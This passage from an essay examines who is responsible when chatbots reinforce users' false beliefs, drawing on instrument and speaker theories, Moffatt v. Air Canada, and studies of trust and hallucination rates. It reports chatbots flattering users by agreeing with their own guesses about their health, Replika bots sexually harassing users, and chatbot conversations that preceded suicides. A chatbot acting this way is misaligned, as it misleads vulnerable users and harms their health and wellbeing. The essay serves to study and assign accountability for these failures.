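An obvious objection is that many users are not pretending. Mallory concedes that some are deluded, and that a person arguing with a bot on Twitter would rightly deny that it was a game. The woman with the headaches fits neither description well. She knows that she is using a program, yet she pays an electrician because of its reply. This doesn't show that she has stopped pretending, since people also act on a calculator's answers. But players have to know which parts of the game are true outside it. People who call Italy a boot don't conclude that it is made of leather. In her game, an adviser has thought about her story and found it convincing, when in fact a program has produced a sentence that was likely given her question and the model's training. If she becomes surer because the adviser approves, she is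 treating a false part of the fiction as true, even though she would say, if asked, that the chatbot is only a machine.

### A library without a librarian

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) class large models with writing, print and libraries, and also with markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use what others have learned. A market price condenses many facts about production into one number, and a language model condenses an enormous body of text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's replies. People find such systems easier to think about as characters, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, writes elsewhere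 that the models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

Farrell and colleagues also predicted that scaling up the models would not turn them into intelligent agents. Their comparison of the models to markets does not depend on that prediction, or on the models being weak, because a market is not someone you can talk to, even though it can solve problems that no trader could.

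*AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) reverses the common criticism that chatbot users see a person where there is only a machine. It argues that users mistakenly think they are dealing with just a machine, when the model connects them to the many people who wrote its training texts. If so, the woman may have heard from many speakers. Freiman (2023) rejects this idea in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*. The writers never intended to tell her anything, and treating them as a collective witness would distract from the engineers and institutions behind the product. None of the writers wrote about her meter either, so the library comparison suits a chatbot's general statements about headaches better than its agreement with her suspicion. Even a library catalogue would be a poor one if it kept bringing up whichever book supported the borrower's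 guess.

### Misreading the instrument

If the chatbot is an instrument, the woman misread it. She took its output as information about the meter, when it depended heavily on what she had typed. She is like a man whose thermometer drifts towards whatever temperature he expects, so that when he guesses 39 degrees, it shows 39. No one has lied to him. Either the thermometer is defective or he should have known not to rely on it.

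Goldberg's *Epistemically engineered environments* (2020) offers a way to decide between these. The social practices in which people use instruments entitle them to expect certain things of designers and manufacturers. When a reading is unreliable, whether the resulting belief was justified depends on whether the designers or manufacturers failed to meet such an expectation. Goldberg's subject is justification, but the test also helps with blame. If a company offers its chatbot for questions about health, users may expect it not to confirm a cause merely because they named one, and if it does, the fault is in the design. If the woman had read a plain warning that the chatbot tends to agree with its users, more of the fault would lie in her reliance on it. The standing notice about mistakes does not give that warning, because it does not mention that the errors tend to favour her own guess.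 Goldberg adds that people may expect to hear of innovations that affect their use of an instrument, which matters more for chatbots than for thermometers because an update can change a chatbot overnight.

But a thermometer doesn't give reasons or endorse suspicions. Freiman argues that theories of instrument-based belief were made for gauges and indicator lights. They can explain whether the green light on a phone charger is reliable, but they explain little about the content of a sentence, which is what a chatbot's user comes to believe. So he proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs based on statements in ordinary language from a source that is not human. This category fits the woman's belief, but it doesn't settle who is responsible if that belief is false.

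Defenders of the instrument view can account for a chatbot's reasons more easily than for its endorsement. If the woman asks why her suspicion makes sense, the chatbot may point out that the headaches began in the week of the installation. She can judge that reason for herself, as a mathematician can check an anonymous proof. Endorsement adds someone's approval to the reasons, and on the instrument view there is no one to approve. She should then give the chatbot's "yes" only as much weight as its track record justifies. Few users could do this unaided. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) compares how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new difficulty.

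Petruzella (2026) observes that people treat the outputs of AI systems as testimony in many areas. They judge these outputs true or false, challenge them, accept corrections from them and cite them. Petruzella draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant, who tells people things, and a mere source, from which they can only gather information. Treating outputs as testimony does not prove that chatbots are informants, because many people can make the same mistake, but it does mean that companies can foresee the mistake.

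### Does the absence of a speaker excuse anyone?

If nobody spoke to the woman, nobody lied to her or broke a promise to her. But manufacturers still have duties concerning instruments that don't speak, such as thermometers. Farrell and colleagues point out that editors, peer review and libel law developed to temper the effects of print, and that this took sustained effort from people inside and outside the trade. Sparrow and Flenady argue that if those who vouch for a machine cannot justify their confidence in it, others are not justified in relying on its output. A company that sells a chatbot for advice can hardly claim that no one vouches for the advice.

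They also warn against the opposite injustice of holding people to claims they never made and could not have checked. The engineer who chose a reward signal did not tell the woman that her meter causes headaches. On the instrument view, the engineer is responsible for choosing the signal but not for the claim about the meter. Whoever decided how the instrument appears to users also bears some responsibility.

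Suppose a chemist's shop installs a loudspeaker behind a screen marked "Pharmacist", and an automatic voice agrees with whatever customers suspect is wrong with them. When one customer falls ill, the owner truthfully says that no pharmacist advised her. This does not excuse the owner, because the lack of a pharmacist is what she is complaining about. She trusted the voice as people trust someone who will take responsibility for their advice, and the shop profited from that trust without employing anyone who would.

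Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, object on related grounds that chatbots use phrases such as "I think that" and "I'm sorry" to imitate a moral agent who is not there. These phrases come partly from training and possibly also from hidden instructions that designers write. Some organisations also push customers towards chatbots, for instance by making them wait a long time for a human being. They place the wrong largely in the user's conduct because, they argue, people who treat a chatbot as an equal fail to respect themselves. This seems harsh, since a woman who says "please" to a chatbot has not obviously demeaned herself, and a customer may have no other way to reach her electricity company. But if the imitation is as effective as they describe, users have a complaint against the designers, whether or not it offends anyone's dignity.

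How serious that complaint is depends partly on whether Mallory is right about users. An actor in a white coat deceives nobody in a theatre, and a chatbot that says "I" is a harmless convenience if people know they are playing a game. Critics fear that users who respond to chatbots as real people become vulnerable to emotional dependency and exploitation. Friend and Goffin's *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* examines this worry in relation to the make-believe account. The more users take the chatbot's approval for someone's considered judgement, the more it resembles the voice behind the screen. If nobody is speaking, then, a company may not have told the woman a falsehood, but it may be more at fault for building something that seemed to be telling her the truth.

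## The view that responsibility rests with the companies, whatever the system is

The owner of the chemist's shop chose the voice behind the screen, could have tested it and can switch it off at any time. That seems enough to make the owner responsible for a customer's illness, whether the voice is a speaker, an instrument or something in between. We can apply the same reasoning to chatbots without settling what a chatbot is. A company is responsible for a harm if it could have foreseen and prevented it.

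*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) defends a position of this kind. It begins with grave cases, including two suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Some people, among them the victims' families, hold the companies responsible for such deaths. Others see a moral panic that blames technology for all of young people's mental health problems.

### A duty that does not depend on speech

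According to Voinea and colleagues, anyone who does or makes something has a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm. The duty is pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. They call their account minimal because it covers only harms that people can foresee and have the power to prevent. Someone who fails in this duty is morally to blame, though not necessarily legally liable. For example, a landlord who knows that a stair is loose has this duty even if he has never spoken to the tenants.

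Voinea and colleagues compare chatbots with novels and video games on four dimensions to see how far the two conditions hold for chatbots. They chose these because they think, like Mallory, that users treat a chatbot as a character in a game of make-believe. They leave out feeds, so the feed column here extends their argument.

| | Novel | Video game | Feed (added) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
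| Maker's control | Complete before publication, almost none after | Sets the rules, can patch them later | Does not write the items, can re-rank or remove them at any time | Sets personality and limits, can update them at any time |
| Content | Fixed | Partly fixed | Fixed items in a changing order | New with each message |
| User's part | Reads and interprets | Acts within the rules | Watches, likes and skips | Helps to write the exchange |
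| Experience | Episodes with natural endings | Either episodic or continuous | Continuous | Continuous |

Game players have more influence over what they encounter than novel readers do, and chatbot users have more still, while the makers control less. This seems to favour the AI companies. If Goethe, who wrote every word of *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, was not to blame for the suicides that reportedly followed its publication in 1774, a company that wrote none of its chatbot's words might seem even less to blame.

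Voinea and colleagues reject this inference because Goethe's control ended when the book was published. He could revise later editions, but he could not alter the copies people had already bought or find out how they were reading them. Game developers have more control. Riot Games, which makes *League of Legends*, analyses players' behaviour to detect abuse and intervenes automatically. AI companies have even more, because they can monitor individual conversations and change the product for everyone. When Replika companion chatbots sexually harassed users, their maker, Luka, reduced their capacity for erotic role play. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) report that OpenAI refined its models after being sued by the family of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, and by seven other plaintiffs.

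A company can therefore control how often a kind of reply occurs without controlling any single reply. Suppose that a million people a year ask a chatbot whether some harmless object is causing their symptoms, and it wrongly says yes to 70 per cent of them. If the company could halve that rate by changing the training, 350,000 fewer people a year would get a false answer, although nobody could say in advance which people.

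Foreseeability is harder to establish for belief reinforcement than for the cases that Voinea and colleagues discuss. A monitoring program can look for talk of self-harm, but nothing in the woman's conversation about her meter looks dangerous. The harm comes after the conversation, when she doesn't ring the doctor. The company can still foresee the general type of harm. Voinea and colleagues say that this is enough, and that some risks are predictable from the design alone. After Conlon and Schwardmann found the same lean towards the user in all 102 models they tested, a company could hardly say that it didn't expect its own chatbot to agree with users. Declining to look would be no excuse, because the standard is what a prudent company could have foreseen. The company could fairly object that reading people's conversations about their health invades their privacy. Privacy can outweigh a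 pro tanto duty, but it is not a reason against testing a model before release.

Voinea and colleagues think a company's duty may extend to withdrawing a chatbot that continues to cause grave harm in foreseeable situations despite serious efforts to fix it.

### "Leaky" fiction

A company might reply that users know they are talking to a machine and are solely to blame if they forget. Voinea and colleagues answer that companies design chatbots in ways that make forgetting easier. A novel's chapter headings and last page, or a game's loading screens, remind people that they are dealing with fiction. A conversation with a chatbot looks almost exactly like a conversation with a friend in a messaging app. The chatbot remembers what the user said last week, keeps a steady personality and comments on real events in her life. It may tell her that it missed her when she didn't write. Voinea and colleagues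 call this "leaky" fiction, because the design weakens the barrier between fiction and the real world.

Most users can probably tell the two apart. Children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment styles may find this harder, and a company can foresee that some of its users will be in these groups. Voinea and colleagues suspect that the leakiness is deliberate because it keeps people engaged, but they infer this from the companies' commercial incentives. People might simply find a messaging layout easiest to use. Their conclusion holds either way, because a prudent company would notice the effect even if it hadn't intended it.

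The idea suits companion chatbots better than the chatbot the woman consulted, which was not playing her friend. But a milder leak may have affected her if she took the program's approval for the opinion of someone who had considered her case. Feeds do not leak in quite this way, because when she watches a clip and feels that a person is talking, she is usually right.

### What changes when a feed is added

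In other respects, feeds meet both conditions about as well as chatbots do. The company records what each user watches, can see which kinds of clip are spreading, and can act on that information. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) describes how platforms demote items without removing them, so that a clip remains searchable but no longer appears in the feeds of people who have not looked for it.

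Feed companies even have an advantage in controlling particular sentences. A clip exists before most of its viewers see it, so an employee could watch it once and stop it from reaching a million people. A chatbot writes each reply on request and may give the next person a different one. If responsibility depends on foreseeability and control, feeds and chatbots differ only in degree, and the chatbot company does not always have more of both.

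Even where a chatbot company and a feed company have equal control, the chatbot company has fewer reasons not to intervene. Brown argues that demoting someone's post can frustrate their interest in being heard almost as much as deleting it, and so needs a justification. A feed company that hides clips that blame smart meters for headaches therefore has to weigh the viewers' health against the speakers' freedom. Retraining a chatbot to stop blaming the meters silences nobody, if Brown is right to doubt that language models have interests that a right to free speech could protect. Users have an interest in receiving information, which Brown takes seriously, but a correct answer about headaches serves that interest.

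### One sentence, delivered twice

Matched cases can show whether anything else separates the two. Take the sentence "If your headaches began the week your smart meter went in, the meter is the likely cause." In the first case, a stranger says it in a clip, and the recommender system puts the clip at the top of a woman's feed. In the second, the same woman describes her headaches to a chatbot, which composes the same sentence in reply. Each company knows from its own research that such claims lead some people to put off seeing a doctor. Each could have prevented this one, and doing so would have placed the same burdens on everyone concerned in either case. In both cases she believes the sentence and cancels her doctor's appointment.

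The two companies have broken the same duty of care to the same extent, because the cases hold foresight, control and harm equal. One remaining difference is that a stranger outside the feed company wrote the sentence in the clip. This does not excuse the company, just as blaming the mill does not excuse a shop that knowingly sells contaminated flour. But it does affect who has to defend the claim, because the woman can ask the stranger for his grounds, while the chatbot's reply has no outside author she could ask.

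This difference depends on who composed the words, not on the format. If the feed company had generated the clip with its own model, it would have no outside author to point to either. The chatbot's sentence would have an outside author if the chatbot had quoted the stranger and named him. At present, feeds mostly carry other people's words, while chatbots mostly compose new ones.

The other difference is that the chatbot was answering her. In the clip, "your headaches" means the headaches of anyone watching, but in the reply it means hers, so the same words amount to a judgement on her case. Defenders of the company view can partly explain this difference, because her message included when the headaches began and what she suspected, which made a mistake easier to foresee and a better answer possible.

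They have more trouble with a case in which she believes the sentence but keeps her appointment, and the doctor finds the real cause the next day. The duty of care concerns harm, and she has suffered hardly any. She might still resent getting a careless answer to a direct question about her health, in a way that she would not resent a clip. If that resentment is justified, somebody owes her something beyond the duty of care, and the proxy view offers a candidate for what that is.

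### The chatbot as the company's spokesperson

*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) distinguishes a medium, such as a telephone or a printed book, which transmits a message that someone has already formulated, from a "speech actant", which creates a message of its own. A thermometer is not a speech actant, because its designer can predict the reading from the temperature alone. A navigation program comes much closer, because it can compose directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no one has ever considered.

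Nickel nevertheless finds it absurd to hold a computer to account for an assertion or a promise. He therefore separates supplying the words, which the machine does, from responsibility for them, which can go to the person or company that deploys it. He compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She chooses the brand and speaks to the shopkeeper, but anyone who wants to know why they bought the flour should ask her father. A person or device whose words count as someone else's in this way is a proxy speaker. Butlin and Viebahn deny that language models can assert anything themselves, but they also consider the models' use for proxy assertions on behalf of people.

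The proxy view even explains how a machine can be insincere. In one of Nickel's examples, a coffee retailer pays the engineers of a navigation system to send drivers past its shops and present the route as the fastest. The directions are insincere because someone designed them to mislead, even though the system has no beliefs to hide. By this standard, a chatbot's agreement would be insincere if the company had deliberately made it flatter people who were asking for facts. If the flattery was an unintended result of training, the agreement would only be unreliable.

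Nickel also warned that companies might use a proxy to confuse matters. He imagined an airline-ticket system that overlooked a price rise, and a company that then disowned the system's agreements on the grounds that they did not reflect the company's intentions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided a similar dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets on that basis. Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded claims made after the journey.

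Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

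The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of a website, so it did not need a theory of proxy speech, and it gave no weight to the difference between a medium and a conversational partner. The case was also easy because Air Canada sets its own fares. The company behind a general chatbot has no policy on whether smart meters cause headaches and may never have considered the question.

It is doubtful that such a chatbot is the company's spokesperson in the full sense. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig sets out two conditions for a human spokesperson. The person she represents must authorise her to speak for him, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know that he has chosen her. A chatbot that answers questions about fares on an airline's website plausibly meets both conditions, but the woman's chatbot may meet neither. Its maker has not authorised it to state the company's view of her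 meter, and she probably thinks of it as its own kind of adviser rather than as speaking for the company.

The law can still hold the company responsible for what its chatbot says. Nickel expects legal and institutional norms to partly determine when a computer speaks, and for whom. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome a German ruling that treated Google's AI summaries as an expression of the company's business. But if a society makes chatbots proxies by treating them as proxies, it needs a reason to do so. The most likely reasons are that the company profits from the answers and can improve them, and these bring the argument back to foreseeability and control.

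### Whether a company can answer for what its chatbot tells someone

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that a proxy can do what the view requires, because a speaker owes duties to the particular person addressed. Chatbots seem to make statements and promises to particular people, but nobody can hold the chatbot to them. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. It leaves the person addressed with no one who answers to them, and unlike the gap that many philosophers see when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, it can arise without physical damage.

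Löhr's main example is Alexa 2.0, an imaginary assistant that runs a household and keeps learning from its owner. According to the manual, it will make mistakes for about a year. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Löhr accepts that Amazon owes her the apology and that Alexa is merely a proxy. But Alexa might also tell her the sun is shining when it is not, or agree to turn the oven on at six and fail to do it. Amazon sold her a product that has to learn by making mistakes. Amazon's technicians may find no fault, and they cannot make the device learn what she needs. Löhr concludes that neither Amazon nor any human being is responsible for these failures.

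Löhr ends the paper with a dilemma. People could broaden their concept of responsibility to cover some chatbots, or they could conclude that chatbots do not really speak. He argues that the second option would leave people with no language for what happens in these conversations, because words such as "told" and "promised" imply that someone has made a commitment. He finds the first more attractive.

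Löhr's argument depends heavily on the product learning after it is sold. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can adapt to a user through the conversation and stored notes, but the company decides when to release a new version of the model. Löhr also concedes that Amazon becomes responsible if bad behaviour continues after Alexa should have learned better. Sycophancy is a lasting fault of this kind. The chatbot had it when the woman first used it, and she could not expect it to fade with use, since a chatbot that learned from her reactions might well become more agreeable. So even by Löhr's standard, she has a complaint against the company.

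A newspaper is answerable for the forecasts it prints, even though few people write to it when one is wrong. Similarly, Amazon may be answerable for a chatbot's wrong remark on the weather, even though it would be odd to complain to the company about it. Users do blame the company when a chatbot does something worse. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika users, found that many explicitly blamed Luka, Replika's developer, for the chatbot's sexual behaviour. This does not prove that Luka was responsible, but it counts against the idea that users can see only the chatbot as accountable.

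A company can also owe something to one particular person. Air Canada owed a duty of care to its customer, Moffatt, and Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, notes that people generally regard companies as moral agents. The woman can similarly ask the company why its chatbot agreed with her, and demand that it correct the fault and compensate her for any loss. She cannot ask why the company believed that her meter was to blame, because it never believed this. That part of Löhr's gap remains, since no speaker meant the sentence, but the company still owes her an answer.

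If the company can answer to her, nobody needs to hold the chatbot responsible. Holding it responsible could even harm her, because a chatbot cannot pay compensation and its maker could try the defence that failed for Air Canada. The other half of the dilemma is also less troubling than Löhr suggests. People say that a clock tells the time without thinking it has promised them anything, and longer exchanges can be described as make-believe, as Mallory proposes.

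### The user's share

Companies have sometimes tried to place responsibility elsewhere. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), OpenAI argued in a defamation case that it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements, while another AI company implied in a court motion that the user was responsible. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) warns that end users could take the blame when chatbots reinforce harmful beliefs, a situation it describes using Elish's term "moral crumple zone".

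Users can share the blame, because the test of foreseeability and control applies to them too. The woman could have asked a neutral question, and she could have rung her doctor whatever the chatbot replied. But she probably did not foresee that mentioning the meter would bias the answer towards it. She therefore bears little responsibility for how she worded her question and more for relying on a single reply about her health. She may also feel less responsible than she is, since there is some evidence that delegating judgement to a machine reduces people's sense of responsibility, even when the machine only advises them.

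Someone who steers a chatbot on purpose is in a different position. A man's chatbot might correctly say that his meter is harmless, and he might rephrase the question until its answers become less certain, then instruct it to stop disagreeing with him. He knows he produced the agreement himself, so he has no reason to treat it as evidence. If he shows the reply to his wife as independent confirmation, he deceives her, and most of the blame for her false belief is his.

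Even a user who demands agreement is not the sole author of what the chatbot produces. Brown cites the philosopher Fisher's argument that people who generate text with a model have too little control over it to be its sole authors, because the model determines many of the details. The company also keeps a share of the responsibility, since it could foresee that some people would demand agreement, and it decides how the chatbot responds to them. It may reasonably let the chatbot write a one-sided debate speech for a student who asks for one. It has less excuse if the chatbot abandons a correct answer about a user's health merely because the user keeps insisting otherwise.

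People can deliberately steer a chatbot more easily than a feed. They shape their feeds mostly by watching and skipping, often without noticing, but they can ask a chatbot for agreement in one sentence. A user who understands what he is doing can therefore bear more of the responsibility with a chatbot than he would with a feed. Persistence alone does not show that he understands, because a person in a mental health crisis may press a chatbot for agreement just as hard as the man with the meter, and take each concession as a discovery. Friends and family may not know about these conversations, so the company may be the only one able to notice and intervene.

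## How much authority users give to chatbots

Each of the three positions depends on assumptions about how people take a chatbot's reply. They might take it as someone's word, an instrument reading or a search result. If the woman with the headaches takes "Yes, your suspicion makes sense" as someone's word, it should matter to her who is speaking and whether they mean it. If she takes it as an instrument reading, only the chatbot's record of accuracy should matter to her. If she takes it as a search result, she should want to see the page it came from.

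The comparison with search engines fits least well. A search engine lists possible sources, but *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026) notes that a chatbot gives a ready-made recommendation, usually in the first or second person. Jake Moffatt, the Air Canada customer, relied on the chatbot's answer about refunds even though it linked to the page with the actual rule. It is harder to tell whether people treat a reply as someone's word or as a reading from an instrument, partly because studies of trust often combine three different perceptions.

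### Knowledgeable, sincere or an agent

A user may think that a chatbot is knowledgeable, that it is sincere, that it cares about her, or that it is an agent that chose its answer and could have chosen another. She can believe some of these things without believing the others. A medical encyclopedia, for example, is knowledgeable but doesn't care about its readers, and a devoted grandmother may give sincere advice about headaches that is wrong.

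Perceived sincerity and agency matter most to the view that a chatbot takes on a speaker's duties. On Hinchman's account, telling is an invitation to trust, and the woman can hardly accept an invitation unless she thinks someone has made it. The instrument view requires only that users judge what the chatbot knows, and it treats their other perceptions as mistakes or parts of a game. If the companies are responsible, any of these perceptions can matter, provided that the company could foresee both the perception and the harm it leads to. The remedies differ, however. A company can correct overconfidence in a chatbot's knowledge by making the chatbot more accurate or more modest, but neither change helps a user who thinks the chatbot is fond of her.

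Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025), in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, describe how users give a chatbot a social role, and the qualities that go with it, when the chatbot lacks the abilities the role requires. They compare this to a popular entomology teacher who has to teach the history of music. He plays the clarinet and has read a few books over the summer. With a confident manner and vague but credible answers, he lets the class believe he is an expert. In the same way, a chatbot that has explained a blood test well may start to seem like a doctor.

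Ferrario and colleagues also reject the idea that users are safe if they treat the chatbot as a character playing a part. They argue that these mistakes arise because users play along. If they are right, the make-believe Mallory describes protects users less than it seems to.

### Confidence and accuracy

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how much people think language models know. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read 40 answers a language model had given to exam or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Most answers came with an explanation. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to each answer.

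They measured two things. One was calibration. A person is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers that she considers 80 per cent likely to be correct really are correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, the researchers sorted the judgements into bands by confidence and averaged the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |conf_m − acc_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in band m, N is the total number of answers, conf_m is the average confidence in that band and acc_m is the share of its answers that were correct. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in 20 answers, of which 12 are correct, and 50 per cent confident in another 20, of which 10 are correct. Her error is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0, or 0.15. The participants' error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy.

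The other measure was how well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones, scored as how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The models' internal confidence scored 75 to 78 per cent, but the confidence of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 60. The models' internal probabilities contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey to readers.

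Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also made participants more confident, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. When the researchers simulated a chatbot that matched these phrases to its internal confidence, both gaps between people and models narrowed.

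People could take "I am not sure" as a speaker declining to vouch for a claim or as an instrument's margin of error. The effect of length is more revealing, because a person who explains something at length has usually thought about it, whereas a longer display doesn't make a thermometer more accurate. The participants may have judged the models partly as they would judge people. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes related work by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people guess what others know. The researchers argue that people form beliefs about language models the same way they form beliefs about each other, as when someone whose friend is fussy about grammar assumes that the friend also constructs sentences well. A user who has seen a chatbot write a flawless letter may therefore expect too much of it when she asks about headaches. But she could make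 the same mistake about a well-written encyclopedia, so the mistake doesn't necessarily mean that she thinks of the chatbot as a speaker.

Deferring to the models was reasonable, since people without specialist knowledge had little to gain by overruling them. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82 per cent of their answers matched the model's. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time.

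The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, which are now old. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63 per cent of them correctly. The same trust would be less misplaced in a 2026 model answering everyday questions.

### How often current models guess

Leading models now know far more, but some still tend to answer when they do not know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this tendency with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

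wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published by Artificial Analysis in November, reports a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Of the questions that Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59 per cent and a partial answer or none to the rest. The lowest rate on the current list is 4 per cent, which two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, reach at particular settings.

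The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to believe an answer. Suppose two models each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 25, one model guesses at the 59 per cent rate and gives about 15 wrong answers, so 84 per cent of its definite answers are correct. The other guesses at the 4 per cent rate and gives one wrong answer, so 99 per cent of its definite answers are correct. A user has much better reason to rely on a definite answer from the second model, even though both get the same number right, but she cannot see this from a single fluent reply.

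A model can achieve a low rate by declining most questions, so a low rate does not show that it knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8 per cent. The rate can also change sharply from one model to the next. In September 2026, on an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found a rate of 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A user who had learned how far to trust one would have had to relearn this for the other.

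This benchmark measures a slightly different problem from the woman's. A model may have learned that smart meters are harmless and still call her suspicion sensible because she seems to hope for a yes, so a chatbot that rarely guesses could still mislead her.

### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

If people take a reply as someone's word, they should respond differently when the apparent speaker changes but the messages stay alike. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or some other claim that experts reject. Each participant had a short conversation in which GPT-4o argued against the belief. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". They also instructed the model to sound human in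 some conversations and neutral in others.

Neither change made a significant difference. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other claims by about 5. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45 per cent later wrote about a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result was the same when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI.

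Boissin and colleagues conclude that facts and evidence persuaded people, whoever seemed to be presenting them. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand likewise varied features of such conversations across eight groups, with 1,297 participants, and the effect survived most of the changes. This favours the instrument view, because people can weigh an argument without anyone vouching for it. But the labels "AI" and "expert" both suggest knowledge. Boissin and colleagues mainly varied whether people thought they were talking to a human, so their experiment does not show that people would listen as readily to a source they thought ignorant.

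In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that the label did matter for conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Their 554 participants, from the United States and Britain, had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Two groups debated their belief with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds, and a control group chatted with it about the fire service. One debating group knew it was talking to an AI. The researchers told the other group that it was talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and by 13 with the human one. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to feel less threatened by a machine.

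Greater knowledge is unlikely to explain the human label's advantage, since none of the supposed humans was a medical expert. Participants rated them as more neutral than the AI, and a statistical analysis linked about 4 points of the difference to this perception. That analysis is only suggestive, because participants gave these ratings after the debate, and those who had changed their minds may have rated whoever persuaded them more favorably. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, so those who remained in the human-label group may have been more gullible.

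Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source matters more in health because people have more at stake, and that users may have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. They also cite evidence that people trust medical advice less when it carries an AI label. This is compatible with the overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues found, because people can rank chatbots below other sources and still trust a particular answer too much. The woman may trust her doctor more than any chatbot and still act on a chatbot's reply when the surgery is closed.

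Perceived bias can weaken a chatbot's influence too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), participants who received the stronger of two treatments rated the chatbot less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and their general trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10. This doesn't clearly support the speaker view, because people want instruments to be impartial as well as speakers to be honest. For example, customers stop trusting a butcher's scales when they hear that he has tampered with them, even though they don't regard the scales as a speaker.

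Perceived agency mattered less. Ballot and colleagues asked participants in the AI group whether the chatbot had intended its replies and could have chosen to respond differently. Their answers had almost no relation to how far their beliefs changed, with a correlation of 0.02. This counts against the idea that chatbots persuade people by seeming to be agents. It does not show that people treat chatbots as mere instruments, because people can respond to something out of social habit without believing it is an agent. Oleksa describes older experiments by Nass, Steuer and Tauber in which experienced computer users were polite to a computer even though they knew it was a machine, rating it better when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did.

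Oleksa's own experiment concerned warmth. He gave 108 people four moral dilemmas, and a chatbot then advised them in a caring tone, in a tone that presented the problem as a shared one, or neutrally. He measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (revised judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

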